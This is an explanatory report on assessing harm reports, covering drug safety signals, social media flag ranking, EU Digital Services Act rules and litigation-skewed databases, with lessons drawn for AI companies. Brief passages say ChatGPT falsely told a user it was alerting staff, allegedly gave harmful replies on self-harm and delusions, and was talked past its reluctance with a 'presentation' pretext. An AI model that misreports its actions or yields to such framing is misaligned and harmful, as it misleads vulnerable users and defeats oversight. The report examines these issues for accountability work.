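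Another 23 emails described doctors who raised the dose when one might have expected them to lower it. Some seem to have taken "I feel worse" to mean that the drug was not working yet. One patient told the doctors about sleeping constantly and self-harming, and they raised the dose from 20 to 30 milligrams a day. In its 2004 report, two years after patients had described this problem, the Committee advised doctors to consider a side effect when a patient is doing badly early in treatment, and warned that raising the dose may make things worse.

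Medawar and Herxheimer also reread 91 professional reports of suicidal behaviour in full. In one, the database gave the time between starting paroxetine and the suicide as 18 days. According to the report's text, the patient had taken a low dose for two weeks and died on the fourth day of a higher one. In another, the database recorded 181 days, but the man had hanged himself four days after abruptly stopping the drug. The MHRA says that its software calculated these intervals from the date the patient first took the drug, and that staff had not always removed misleading results.

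When they used the text as well as the codes, they found that 22 of the 91 cases occurred in the first week of treatment, 11 followed a dose increase and 16 involved withdrawal. These 49 cases (54%) all occurred around a change in the amount of drug in the body, which they considered a pattern the regulator had missed.

But people start an antidepressant, or take more of it, when they feel especially bad, so suicidal behaviour would cluster around those dates even if the drug were harmless. The Committee noted that the risk of self-harm in depressed people is highest around the time they first seek medical help, and it judged the evidence on dose changes "not robust". Medawar was not a neutral reader, because he had been in dispute with the regulator for years, and the BBC had paid both men to assess the emails. Still, rereading the reports produced a hypothesis worth testing that the original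 coding would have hidden.

The MHRA argued in its letter that reports generally cannot prove that a drug caused a reaction, especially one that resembles the illness the drug treats. This is correct, so more reports of the same kind will never settle the matter. A regulator that accepts the argument needs to look for other evidence as soon as the reports start arriving.

The UK regulator was slow to do so. A published case series first raised the question about Prozac in 1990. In 1992 the official newsletter reported "little to support" the idea that Prozac made people suicidal or aggressive. In June 2000 the Committee concluded that it could not say whether SSRIs caused suicidal behaviour in a small group of patients, and decided to review the question every two or three years. It also had a general warning about the early stages of treatment added to the leaflets. A group of experts did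 not recommend a study using general practitioners' records until November 2002, a month after the Panorama programme.

The clearest answer came from clinical trials in children and teenagers. The Committee received the paroxetine trial data shortly after it set up its working group in May 2003. By June it had advised that the risks of treating depression with paroxetine outweighed the benefits for under-18s, and by December it had reached the same view of five similar drugs. For adults, the 2004 report could not rule out a modest increase in suicidal thoughts and self-harm compared with a placebo, though it found no increase compared with older antidepressants.

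In October 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration required antidepressants to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts in children and teenagers. It extended the warning in 2007 to young adults, a group in which the UK Committee had found no clear evidence of a higher risk. This suggests that the UK regulator should have treated the widows' and parents' question as open from the start, although it doesn't establish whether paroxetine caused any particular death they described to the BBC.

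An AI company that receives reports of delusions could likewise start comparing versions of its model without waiting to learn which reporters would have become ill anyway.

### The thyroxine tablets in New Zealand

Researchers at the University of Bristol found that doctors' reports about paroxetine also rose sharply after each of three Panorama programmes about the drug. According to Zenopa, the rate went from 8.3 to 13.4 reports per 100,000 prescriptions, while five official announcements in the same period raised reporting by only about 5%. Paroxetine's withdrawal reactions were real before and after the broadcasts. In New Zealand, however, a surge in reports after publicity was probably mostly false alarms.

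About 70,000 New Zealanders were taking Eltroxin, a thyroxine tablet, because their thyroid glands made too little of the hormone. In mid-2007 the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, began supplying a new version. *Eltroxin Formulation Change*, by New Zealand's drug regulator, Medsafe, explains that the thyroxine was identical and came from the same factory in Austria. The inactive ingredients were different, and the yellow 100-microgram tablet became white.

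Before October 2007, New Zealand's national reporting centre had received 14 reports of harm suspected to come from thyroxine. bpac (2008), which advises doctors there on prescribing, counted 462 reports about the new version by 4 August 2008, 419 of them after news coverage began in mid-June. The total reached about 1,400 by the end of the year. Patients reported weight gain, exhaustion and muscle pain, which can be signs of too little thyroid hormone, but also itching, eye pain and nausea, which usually are not. The tablets came from Germany and contained no monosodium glutamate, despite online rumours that they came from India and contained it.

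Medsafe had the manufacturer retest every batch supplied to New Zealand, and an independent laboratory tested them as well. The tablets contained what the label listed, including the right amount of thyroxine. An earlier study had found the new version bioequivalent to the old one, which means people absorb about the same amount of the drug from each, at about the same rate. Medsafe also asked several other countries using the new tablets, and none with a comparable reporting system was seeing a rise in reports, according to its statement on Scoop.

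In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared reports in the month before and the month after three television news items. The median number of reports a day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first item. It rose from 6 to 18.5 after the second, and only the symptoms that item had mentioned increased significantly. The third had no clear effect on the total. Auckland, where the news media covered the story less, has about 31% of New Zealand's population but produced 16% of the reports.

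Some of the increase may have been a nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms because they expect a treatment to harm them. But sincere reports can be wrong even if the news caused no symptoms. Suppose that 10% of the 70,000 patients would have a headache in any given week without the new tablets. In their first week on the tablets, 7,000 of them would have a headache that the tablets did not cause. If the news leads one in 50 of those people to suspect the tablets and report the headache, the regulator receives 140 reports from people who did have headaches but were wrong about the cause.

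Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) dispute that this was only a scare. In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, they argue that patients normally report very few side effects and that the news coverage temporarily corrected this. The figures give them some support. If 419 of the first 462 reports followed the coverage, 43 came before it, three times as many as in all the years before the change.

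Medsafe expected a small number of patients to notice a real difference. Bioequivalence is an average across a group, and small changes in how much thyroxine a person absorbs can matter. If only 2% of patients had been affected, that would have been 1,400 people, as many as reported symptoms, so the number of reports can't settle the dispute. The lack of a similar rise abroad and the way symptoms followed the television news are better evidence. They suggest that most patients who reported symptoms blamed the wrong cause, though a minority may have been right.

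In any case, the patients needed help. Someone who is exhausted and gaining weight may need a different dose, whatever they think of the tablet's new ingredients. Medsafe's *Eltroxin update* (2009) reminded doctors to check thyroid function whenever a patient changed brands. New Zealand had approved two alternative brands in October 2008, and reports fell from 492 in September to 21 in November. We can't tell from that fall who was right, because an alternative would help someone who was absorbing too little thyroxine and reassure someone who was merely frightened. According to Medsafe's *MHRA Independent Eltroxin Review*, a later review by the UK's MHRA, commissioned by New Zealand's health ministry, concluded that Medsafe had acted appropriately.

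### A similar complaint that was right

In autumn 2011 the MHRA noticed complaints that another thyroxine tablet, made by Teva, did not work as well as its rivals. About 1.3 million people in the UK took thyroxine, but the MHRA's *Report on the Suspension of the Teva Marketing Authorisation for Levothyroxine* (2013) counts only 17 reports about thyroxine tablets of all brands between January 2010 and early February 2012. Of these, 13 concerned Teva's 100-microgram tablet, when its 30 to 37% share of the market would suggest five or six.

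Most of the reports from 2011 onwards included blood tests for thyroid-stimulating hormone, which rises when the body has too little thyroxine. Levels of the hormone had risen in clusters of patients after they changed to Teva's tablets. The reports rarely described the patients' symptoms.

Teva's tablets contained the correct amount of thyroxine and passed the routine tests. The MHRA's laboratory then found that they released substantially less of the drug in water than the other brands it tested. The agency suspended the product's licence on 16 February 2012, partly because Teva was also using an unregistered manufacturing process. Investigators later suspected a change in the ingredient that binds the tablet together. The routine test of how well the tablets dissolved was probably not sensitive enough to detect the fault.

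Thirteen reports in Britain were better evidence than hundreds in New Zealand, mainly because they included blood test results, which patients' expectations were unlikely to affect. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the chat log.

How much a reassuring test result should count depends on the test. In New Zealand, a study had compared the new tablet with the old one in people, which is much stronger evidence than a routine check on a batch. An AI company that responds to a complaint by rerunning its standard safety tests may be closer to Teva's position, as OpenAI's experience with version HH suggests.

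### Why true reports got nowhere

In 2018 the UK government announced a review of how the health system responds when patients and families raise concerns about a treatment. According to the IMMDS Review's *Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review report* (2020), it examined Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test; sodium valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder; and vaginal mesh implants. Most of the people who had complained were women. Baroness Julia Cumberlege, who led the review, found the system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive", as quoted in Quarterly Medical Law Review's *The Independent Medicines & Medical Devices Safety Review (The Cumberlege Review)* (2020). Mills & Reeve's *Patient safety the golden thread* says she also thought it was bad at spotting trends and often very slow to act once it had decided to. The review also criticised clinicians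 who dismissed women's symptoms as normal or as "women's problems".

These criticisms, like the paroxetine case, involve several different failures, and curing one of them does little for the rest.

Sometimes nobody collects a patient's report. Medawar and Herxheimer cite a survey of the first 20 years of the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which only 16% of National Health Service doctors had ever sent in a card. A patient's experience reached the regulator only if the patient mentioned it and the doctor thought the drug might be responsible and filled in a form. The obvious remedy is to let patients report for themselves, which an independent review recommended in May 2004 and the government accepted. A Dutch study from 1996 had already found that patients identified nine previously unknown suspected reactions to paroxetine as often as professionals did, and generally sooner.

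Coding can lose important information from a report, but sometimes the report never contained it. One Yellow Card about a woman who had taken an overdose of paroxetine produced at least ten database entries, including "eyelid retraction" and "taste altered", but none explained why she had taken the overdose. Better codes would have helped with the reports of electric shocks, but not with this card, because the doctor had left the reason out. Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues suggest attaching the patient's own account to the professional's report.

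Staff may also keep every detail but never read the reports together. The MHRA stored an image of each original card and said that its assessors examined all the information when they investigated a risk. But the question about dose changes came up only when two outsiders reread 91 reports side by side. Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues propose giving all the reports on one group of drugs to one or two people, who would study them closely and follow up the important ones. They also suggest an experiment in which experts assess the same reports twice, first spread out over time and then all in one sitting. An AI company could easily try this with old harm reports whose outcome it already knows.

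The last failure is to explain a symptom by the kind of person who has it, which is similar to diagnostic overshadowing. The doctor who attributed electric shocks to anxiety had the report in the patient's own words and could have asked more about it. Collecting more reports would not have changed this doctor's mind, and the doctor might have attributed those to anxiety too. A better approach is to ask what each explanation predicts. A withdrawal reaction would be expected to start within a day or two of a missed tablet and stop when the patient takes the next one, but there is no particular reason to expect that timing from returning anxiety. Asking the same question would have been fair to the New Zealand patients, because a blood test could have supported their complaint or pointed to another cause without the doctor first having to decide whether they were the anxious type.

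## What has content moderation learned from weighing users' flags?

A drug regulator can study a signal for months, but a social media company may have to decide the same day whether a threatening post stays online. Users help by sending flags, which are reports that content or an account breaks the platform's rules. Many flags are mistaken and some are malicious, and the largest platforms receive too many for people to read. These companies have therefore had to work out which flags to read first and how much to trust their senders.

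### How platforms order the queue

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that software ranks posts for human review, so reviewers don't take flags in order of arrival. The queue also includes unflagged posts that the company's own systems have detected. Meta (2024), Facebook's parent company, lists three factors in the ranking: how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing the post, and how likely the post is to break the rules. A classifier, a program trained on earlier decisions, can estimate that likelihood. Facebook's systems may remove a post automatically if they rate a violation as nearly certain, and a person reviews less certain cases.

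Meta's reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that people had flagged, too many of which were trivial or clearly within the rules. The company now uses software to resolve some flags, so users can't assume that a person will read the posts they flag.

Giving weight to a post's reach makes sense for spam, but less for a threat against one person. Suppose a company multiplied severity by views by the likelihood of a violation. A spam advert with a severity of 1, 100,000 views and a 95% likelihood would score 95,000. A threat against a named woman with a severity of 1,000, 40 views and a 30% likelihood would score 12,000, so reviewers would deal with the spam first. Meta prioritises posts that could cause serious harm offline as well as posts that are spreading quickly, which should prevent this result. An AI company would have an extreme form of this problem, because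 a private conversation has an audience of one. The closest equivalent of reach for an AI company is the number of people using the same version of the model.

A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions, as Meta's is, can also repeat their mistakes. If reviewers keep clearing a dangerous kind of post because they don't recognise it, the software may learn that such posts are safe and rank later flags about them lower.

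### Scoring the people who send flags

In August 2018 the Washington Post reported that Facebook had begun rating how trustworthy its users were. *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* (Morris, 2018) gives the scale as zero to one. Tessa Lyons, the product manager responsible for fighting misinformation, said in an interview quoted by Boing Boing that "people often report things that they just disagree with". If someone flagged an article as false and a fact-checker agreed, Facebook might give that person's later flags more weight. It would give less weight to flags from someone who flagged articles indiscriminately, including true ones.

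Facebook insisted that no user had a single reputation score, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The measure Lyons described does seem narrower than the headlines suggested, since it was one signal among many and helped the company choose which news stories to review. Meta's 2024 list of ranking factors doesn't include the flagger's record, but Meta may still be using it to estimate how likely a post is to break the rules.

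A simple invented score shows what a record can and can't reveal:

score = (upheld flags + 1) / (all flags + 2)

A flag is upheld if the platform agrees with it, and the total should include only flags that somebody checked. The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting everyone with two imaginary flags, one upheld and one rejected. Without them, a person whose only flag was wrong would score zero, and the platform would expect that person never to be right.

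| Flags checked | Flags upheld | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 18% |
| 9 | 8 | 82% |
| 90 | 10 | 12% |

Someone with 1 of 9 flags upheld scores 2/11, or 18%, which is the chance the platform should expect of upholding a tenth flag if it is like the other nine. But nine flags are not much evidence. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% chance that this person's true rate lies between about 3% and 45%. The tenth result would also change the score, to 25% if the platform upheld the flag and 17% if it did not.

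An 18% chance is a good reason to put a minor complaint lower in the queue, but not to close a case about a grave harm. In the earlier example of reports about medication, a quick check was worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure exceeded 1%. Greater harm can also outweigh a lower chance, so this person's flag should go before one from someone who scores 82% if the harm it alleges is more than four and a half times as great.

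The score also mixes different kinds of flags. Suppose the eight rejected flags were about news articles that the person disliked, and the upheld one was about a threat of violence. If the platform scores the two kinds separately, the person gets 10% for news and 67% for threats. The 67% is based on one flag, so the platform shouldn't rely on it much, but it has no good reason to apply the combined 18% to the person's next flag about a threat.

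People with low scores may also be unable to improve them. If reviewers stop reading this person's flags and the software counts unread flags as rejected, ten more flags will lower the score to 2/21, or about 10%, even if all ten are correct.

Even a score based only on checked flags measures how often reviewers agreed with a user, which may differ from how often the user was right.

### The Kenosha Guard event

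In August 2020, people were protesting in Kenosha, Wisconsin, after a police officer shot Jacob Blake, a Black man. The Kenosha Guard, a militia page on Facebook, created an event whose description urged people to bring weapons. Users flagged the event at least 455 times, according to an internal report that BuzzFeed News saw. That was 66% of all event flags that day, and the next most flagged event had 18.

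Four moderators examined the event, and all decided that it broke no rules. Automated reviews also found no violation. A user who had flagged the group's page for "a credible threat of violence" was told that it didn't go against a specific community standard.

That Tuesday night, a 17-year-old shot and killed two people at the protest. A jury later acquitted him. Fortune (2020) reports that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told employees the company had found no evidence that the teenager followed the Kenosha Guard page. Removing the event might therefore not have prevented the shootings, but Facebook had missed a serious violation of its rules, which it had recently extended to cover militias. Zuckerberg also credited the company with taking the event down the next day, but the page's own moderators had removed it, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook admits it didn’t actually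 remove Kenosha militia event*.

The flags did reach human reviewers, so a better ranking would not have helped much. Zuckerberg said the complaints had gone to contractors who knew little about how certain militias operate. When the team responsible for dangerous organisations looked, it recognised the violation. Four reviewers who lack the same knowledge are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. An AI company would probably learn more from showing a delusional conversation to one person who understands psychosis than from showing it to four support agents.

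If Facebook had applied the invented score to these flags, it would have penalised people for being right. Someone with three earlier flags, all upheld, would have fallen from 80% to 67% when the moderators cleared the event. A company that scores its reporters should correct their scores whenever it reverses a decision. Few companies would do this unless their software did it automatically.

The employee who wrote the internal report proposed that Facebook watch for spikes in flags about events and investigate them immediately. This is similar to disproportionality in drug safety, because the 66% share was remarkable however reliable the individual flaggers were. It has the same weakness, since people acting together can cause a spike.

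### When a spike is an attack

Lyons told the Washington Post that some people flag a story because they are "intentionally trying to target a particular publisher". If a platform automatically removes posts after a certain number of flags, a group can silence someone by flagging their posts, without persuading a reviewer.

Suppose a platform hides a post when the scores of the people who flagged it add up to 50. A group opens 120 new accounts and flags a critic's post from each. Under the invented formula, every newcomer starts at 50%, or 0.5, so the group's scores add up to 60 and the platform hides the post. Ten experienced flaggers with scores of 82% would add up to about 8. A starting score of 50% is too high if most newcomers' flags are wrong. If the platform upholds one in ten of them, newcomers should start at 10%, and the 120 accounts would add up to 12.

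A lower starting score makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because the group could open more accounts or build good records by flagging obvious spam for a few weeks. The main mistake is adding the scores together as if each account belonged to a different person who had judged the post independently. If ten people flag a post because the same man asked them to, their flags are worth closer to one independent flag than ten.

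Reviewers can't distinguish the critic's post from the Kenosha event by the number of flags alone, since both would have hundreds and very few other posts would. But a reviewer who opens them can see that the event asks people to bring weapons, while the critic's post is merely rude about somebody. When flags spike, a person who knows the subject should review the post promptly, and the platform should not hide it simply because the number is large. This rule would have worked in Kenosha and protected the critic.

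Legal notices can do even more damage than ordinary flags, because a company that ignores one may become liable for the material. Automattic, which runs the website host WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that bad actors continue to exploit the US copyright law that lets people demand the removal of material online. It adds that they increasingly use AI to exploit both this law and the European Union's Digital Services Act.

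### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, contains unusually detailed rules on how companies must treat people who report content. It sets some duties for every hosting service, meaning a service that stores information for its users, and more for online platforms, which also make that information available to the public.

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content electronically. The form must let senders explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, such as a web address, provide their name and email address, and state that they honestly believe the notice is accurate and complete. People reporting sexual offences against children don't have to give their names. The company must confirm receipt, decide on the notice in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", tell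 the sender the decision and how to contest it, and disclose any use of automation.

The sender has to believe what the notice says, but doesn't have to be a lawyer or a victim, or be mentally well. A deluded person can honestly make the required statement about something untrue. The rule is designed to deter liars, but the company still has to examine what sincere senders say.

Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain, free of charge, about an online platform's decision. This right covers people whose notice the platform refused to act on and people whose post or account it removed. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform can't leave them entirely to software. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. Its decisions aren't binding, but if it sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees. A user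 who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless they manifestly acted in bad faith. This matters for people who were wrong because of an illness, since being mistaken is not the same as acting in bad faith.

Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations with proven expertise in identifying a certain kind of illegal content. The priority applies only within their area of expertise. Trusted flaggers must be independent of the platforms, work carefully, accurately and objectively, and publish a report on their notices at least once a year. A national regulator awards the status, so a platform can't reserve it for organisations it finds agreeable. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the regulator, which can suspend the status while it investigates and revoke it after hearing the organisation's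 side.

Article 23 deals with the opposite kind of record. If someone frequently sends notices or complaints that are manifestly unfounded, an online platform must stop processing them for a reasonable period. It has to warn the person beforehand and judge each case individually, considering at least four things:

- how many manifestly unfounded notices the person sent in a given period
- what proportion of the person's notices they made up
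- how serious the misuse was and what consequences it had
- what the person intended, if the platform can tell

The platform must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples, and publish the number of people it suspends.

The person with 1 of 9 flags upheld would have a high rejection rate, 89%, but few flags. More importantly, a rejected notice is not necessarily manifestly unfounded. Human reviewers rejected the flags about the Kenosha event four times, but nobody could reasonably call those flags manifestly unfounded.

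Article 23 is harder to apply to a delusional person. Someone who sends 40 notices a week about secret messages hidden in advertisements may well be sending manifestly unfounded notices without meaning any harm. The lack of bad intent should count in this person's favour, but Article 23 doesn't make bad intent a condition for suspension. It also doesn't require the platform to keep checking the person's notices for emergencies, so the platform could leave the forty-first unread even if it described a real threat to someone's life. An AI company that suspends a persistent reporter should at least keep screening the person's messages for immediate danger, which would take far less work than investigating every allegation.

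Platforms have found these duties difficult. The accountancy firm KPMG compared the independent audits that the Act requires of the largest services and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative audit opinions in 2024/2025, especially those in Articles 20, 22 and 23. The safeguards therefore show what EU lawmakers thought fair treatment should involve, but not that anyone has achieved it on a large scale.

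### Does the Act cover conversations with ChatGPT?

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to 30 September 2026.

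The designation brings extra duties from January 2027, with fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue. The duties listed by Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* include assessing and reducing the risks the service creates for society, submitting to yearly audits, and giving approved researchers access to data. None of them requires OpenAI to answer an individual who reports harm. They could still help such people indirectly, because the risks the company must assess include effects on users' physical and mental well-being.

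It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites Politico reporting that the designation largely leaves out actual conversations. A request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a "related system", though the Commission has not settled this. If it does count, OpenAI would have to assess its risks along with those of search.

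The rules on notices raise a separate difficulty because they were written for material that users provide. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service for users' prompts and for custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that paying users set up with their own instructions, but not for its replies, because the model produces them. They argue that only custom GPTs open to the public also meet the definition of an online platform. If this reading is correct, a man who complains about a private reply from ordinary ChatGPT may have no right to an appeal under Article 20, and Article 23 would not protect him from having his complaints ignored.

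Stan points out that platform law generally shields companies from liability for what their users upload. This is a reason not to stretch the definition of hosting to include a chatbot's replies. Treating a reply as somebody else's material might give the user a better complaints procedure, but also give the company a defence against the complaint.

In practice, OpenAI goes further than this narrow reading. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the ordinary chat interface and states that users can challenge certain moderation decisions under Article 20. OpenAI also has a web form for notices under Article 16. If a user chooses the wrong category for a violation, OpenAI's reviewers act on the category they think is correct, which helps people too distressed to choose carefully. But they close a report when the content breaks neither the law nor the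 company's terms. A reply that encourages a delusion might break neither, and an AI company still needs to know about it.

*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's EU reporting form by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers set up an account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They then sent OpenAI a separate report for each of the 20 replies they considered most harmful. Two weeks later they had received one response, which came after seven days and didn't identify the report it was answering.

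This was a small test by a group that campaigns against such companies, and it measured whether OpenAI responded to the reports, not whether it reviewed them. OpenAI may have read all 20 reports, or meant its single response to cover all of them, but a real child would have known no more about that than the researchers did. The researchers had also sometimes overcome the chatbot's reluctance by telling it that the material was for a presentation. The chatbot's replies were real even though the girl was invented, so a company that discovered the deception and discarded the reports would have lost accurate information about its model.

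OpenAI's contact point for EU users is now an AI chat interface on its help site, and the company also lists a telephone number. The number would have helped the mother in Utah, who couldn't find one. The chat interface could cause trouble for people like Brooks, who would have to trust another chatbot to pass on their complaint after ChatGPT falsely told them it was alerting OpenAI's staff.

### Flags and private conversations

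Anyone could open the Kenosha militia's Facebook event and read the instruction to bring weapons. A harm report to an AI company usually concerns a conversation that only the user and the company can see, so other users can't confirm it and outside experts can examine only what the user shows them. The company is also judging its own product. Facebook had some reasons to leave the militia's event alone, but it could admit that the event was dangerous without admitting that it had written it. An AI company that upholds a report about its model's reply may be giving the user evidence for a lawsuit.

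The number of flags is also less useful for private conversations. On Facebook, hundreds of people could flag the same event, and software could count the flags without interpreting the complaints. If a chatbot gave the same dangerous advice to 455 people, the company would receive at most a few reports, each about a different conversation and worded differently. The company wouldn't see a spike until somebody grouped the reports by what the model allegedly did.

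Scores for individual reporters would probably add little. Platforms can learn from people who flag posts every week, but most people who suffer a crisis involving a chatbot will presumably report it once. If 95 of every 100 reporters are new, the invented formula gives all 95 the same 50% score, and a company can't use that to decide whose report to read first. It would do better to measure how often each kind of allegation proves correct, since it will see many reports about medication even if it never hears from the same person twice.

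Reports are harder to fake when they concern the sender's own conversation, because the company can check its logs. A group of 120 people could claim that a model had told them to stop taking their pills, but they would need 120 logged conversations in which it did so. Even if they had set out to get that response, the company would want to know how they did it.

Reports like Doe's, which ask the company to ban another user, are much easier to abuse. Somebody with a grudge could report an innocent person and ask friends to do the same. The company should treat the request to investigate the model separately from the request to close the account. If the accusation is false, reviewing the model's behavior does little harm, but closing the account punishes an innocent person. Article 17 of the Act requires hosting services to give users a clear statement of reasons when suspending their accounts.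 An AI company should do the same, although it may have to withhold the name of a reporter who is afraid of the user.

AI companies could also borrow the idea of trusted flaggers. Crisis lines, psychiatric hospitals and groups that support families could send reports directly to staff who understand them, and could help patients who can't manage a form. The Act's conditions would be sensible here too, particularly that the organisation be independent of the company and chosen by someone else. But every report that goes to the front of the queue delays another, and people without an organisation to help them would wait longest. Brooks, who had a complete transcript and wrote to OpenAI himself, would have been one of them. A company that introduces a priority route should reserve some of its reviewers for everyone else.

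## What changes when the reporter is suing or will not stop complaining?

Brooks eventually sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project and another legal group filed his complaint on 6 November 2025, along with six other complaints, and many more have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints from two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive claims about safety, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). An AI company in this position has to assess harm reports from people who are suing it and from people who came forward because they read about someone who was.

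### What a lawsuit does to the evidence

A plaintiff seeking money has a reason to leave things out, and their lawyer's job is to present the case favourably. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) opens with words that ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Lines on the day he attempted suicide. His lawyers chose that passage, and someone who reads only the opening can't tell what came before it, but OpenAI can check if it still has the log. The quotation is probably accurate, because inventing one would give the company an easy way to discredit the rest of the case. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the messages around it.

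Different documents in a lawsuit deserve different weight. A complaint sets out what lawyers hope to prove, and some of it may be guesswork, as when Doe's lawyers inferred the contents of chat logs they had not seen. Doe's own declaration is better evidence because she could be prosecuted for lying in it, although people can be honestly mistaken under oath. A lawsuit also helps preserve the chat logs, since US companies generally have to keep relevant records once they can reasonably expect to be sued. A judge can then order them to hand the records over.

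Brooks and Doe each wrote to OpenAI about five months before suing. Those emails show what they alleged before they had a lawsuit to win, so a reviewer should compare them with the later court complaint. Allegations added in the complaint deserve more scepticism, but hiring a lawyer later does not make the original report less credible.

### When lawyers send the reports

Litigation can distort a drug regulator's database of harm reports. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (Stobaugh et al., 2013) examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that linked isotretinoin, an acne drug, to inflammatory bowel disease. Lawyers had sent 1,944 of the 2,214 reports (87.8%), compared with 3.6% of reports across all drugs. The lawyers' reports inflated the signal by a factor of 5.82, according to the paper, which did not check whether individual reports were accurate.

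*Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the same database to 2024. By then it held 5,278 reports of the disease, and lawyers had sent 85% of them. Most arrived between 2009 and 2014, around the time of several prominent lawsuits against the manufacturers. Since 2018 there have been fewer than ten a year, although people have kept reporting other problems with isotretinoin in large numbers. We would not expect reports of a real side effect to almost disappear when the lawsuits did. Large studies comparing people taking isotretinoin with similar acne patients found no increase in the disease.

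Leaving out the lawyers' reports would not have been enough to reveal the false alarm. Chen and colleagues report that the disease's share of reported side effects was 558 times as large for isotretinoin as for other drugs. Based on their counts, the ratio would still be about 87 without the 4,483 reports from lawyers. Patients and doctors can also read about a lawsuit, and this probably prompted some of their reports, as television news about thyroxine did in New Zealand.

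Checking a second database did not help either. Chen and colleagues found an even stronger signal for the disease in the European Union's records. But 63% of the isotretinoin reports there came from outside the European Economic Area, so many of them may describe the same American cases.

Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, searched VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine injuries, for words such as "lawyer" and "attorney" and found a similar problem. *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database* (Orac, 2006), a blog post by the surgeon David Gorski, gives their detailed results. Excluding the Lyme disease vaccine, litigation accounted for seven reports in 2000 and 213 in 2002. The share of autism reports linked to litigation rose from zero in 1999 to 35% in 2002. For reports that mentioned thimerosal, a preservative containing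 mercury, it rose from zero in 2000 to 87% in 2002, not counting allergic reactions. A plot of these reports by year would have shown an alarming rise that came largely from legal claims.

Goodman and Nordin warn that failing to exclude reports linked to litigation will "seriously skew trends", and they ask researchers to state which reports they included and excluded. An AI company could follow this advice without deleting any reports by labelling each one with the sender's role and whether a lawsuit is under way, then calculating its figures with and without the reports linked to litigation. It should add the label when the report arrives, because Goodman and Nordin used a word search years later and missed some cases. If the company deleted lawyers' reports, it would lose the accounts of people who had never reported the harm anywhere else, including some whose lawyers have a full transcript.

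The company also needs to know which reports are independent. The eight state lawsuits of October 2026 contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, because the states use the same outside lawyers. The lawsuits are therefore much weaker evidence than eight separate investigations. People who have had delusions involving chatbots also meet online. Futurism's *Reality Check* describes a support group that calls members like Brooks "spiralers". If two reporters use the same unusual phrase, they may share a lawyer or a support group. They may also have got the phrase from the same model, which the company can find out by searching the reporters' logs.

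### People who will not stop complaining

A few people complain for years, and psychiatrists once diagnosed some of them with querulous paranoia. Ombudsman offices investigate complaints that other organisations have failed to resolve. In *Unusually persistent complainants* (2004), Lester, Wilson and colleagues asked staff at six of these offices in Australia to describe 52 such people, along with 44 other complainants of the same sex and similar age who had made broadly similar complaints.

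| | Persistent group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time involved with the office | 35 months | 8.3 months |
| Made more than ten telephone calls | 64% | 7% |
| Sent letters of more than 100 pages | 25% | 2.7% |
| Wanted an acknowledgement of mistreatment and an apology | 67% | 32% |
| Wanted retribution, such as a dismissal or prosecution | 43% | 11% |
| Had no substantial loss, in the staff's view | 31% | 9% |

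Some of these differences exist because staff chose the first group for being persistent. The last row is more informative. Staff thought that 31% of the persistent complainants had suffered no substantial loss, so most of them probably had. Yet staff acknowledged trying to avoid contact with nearly half of this group, and felt rapport or sympathy with only 12% of it, compared with 86% of the others.

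Staff had reason to be wary of the persistent complainants, about half of whom made threats by telephone or in person. Sixteen percent threatened to kill themselves if they did not get a satisfactory result. These threats are another reason to keep screening a persistent reporter's messages for danger.

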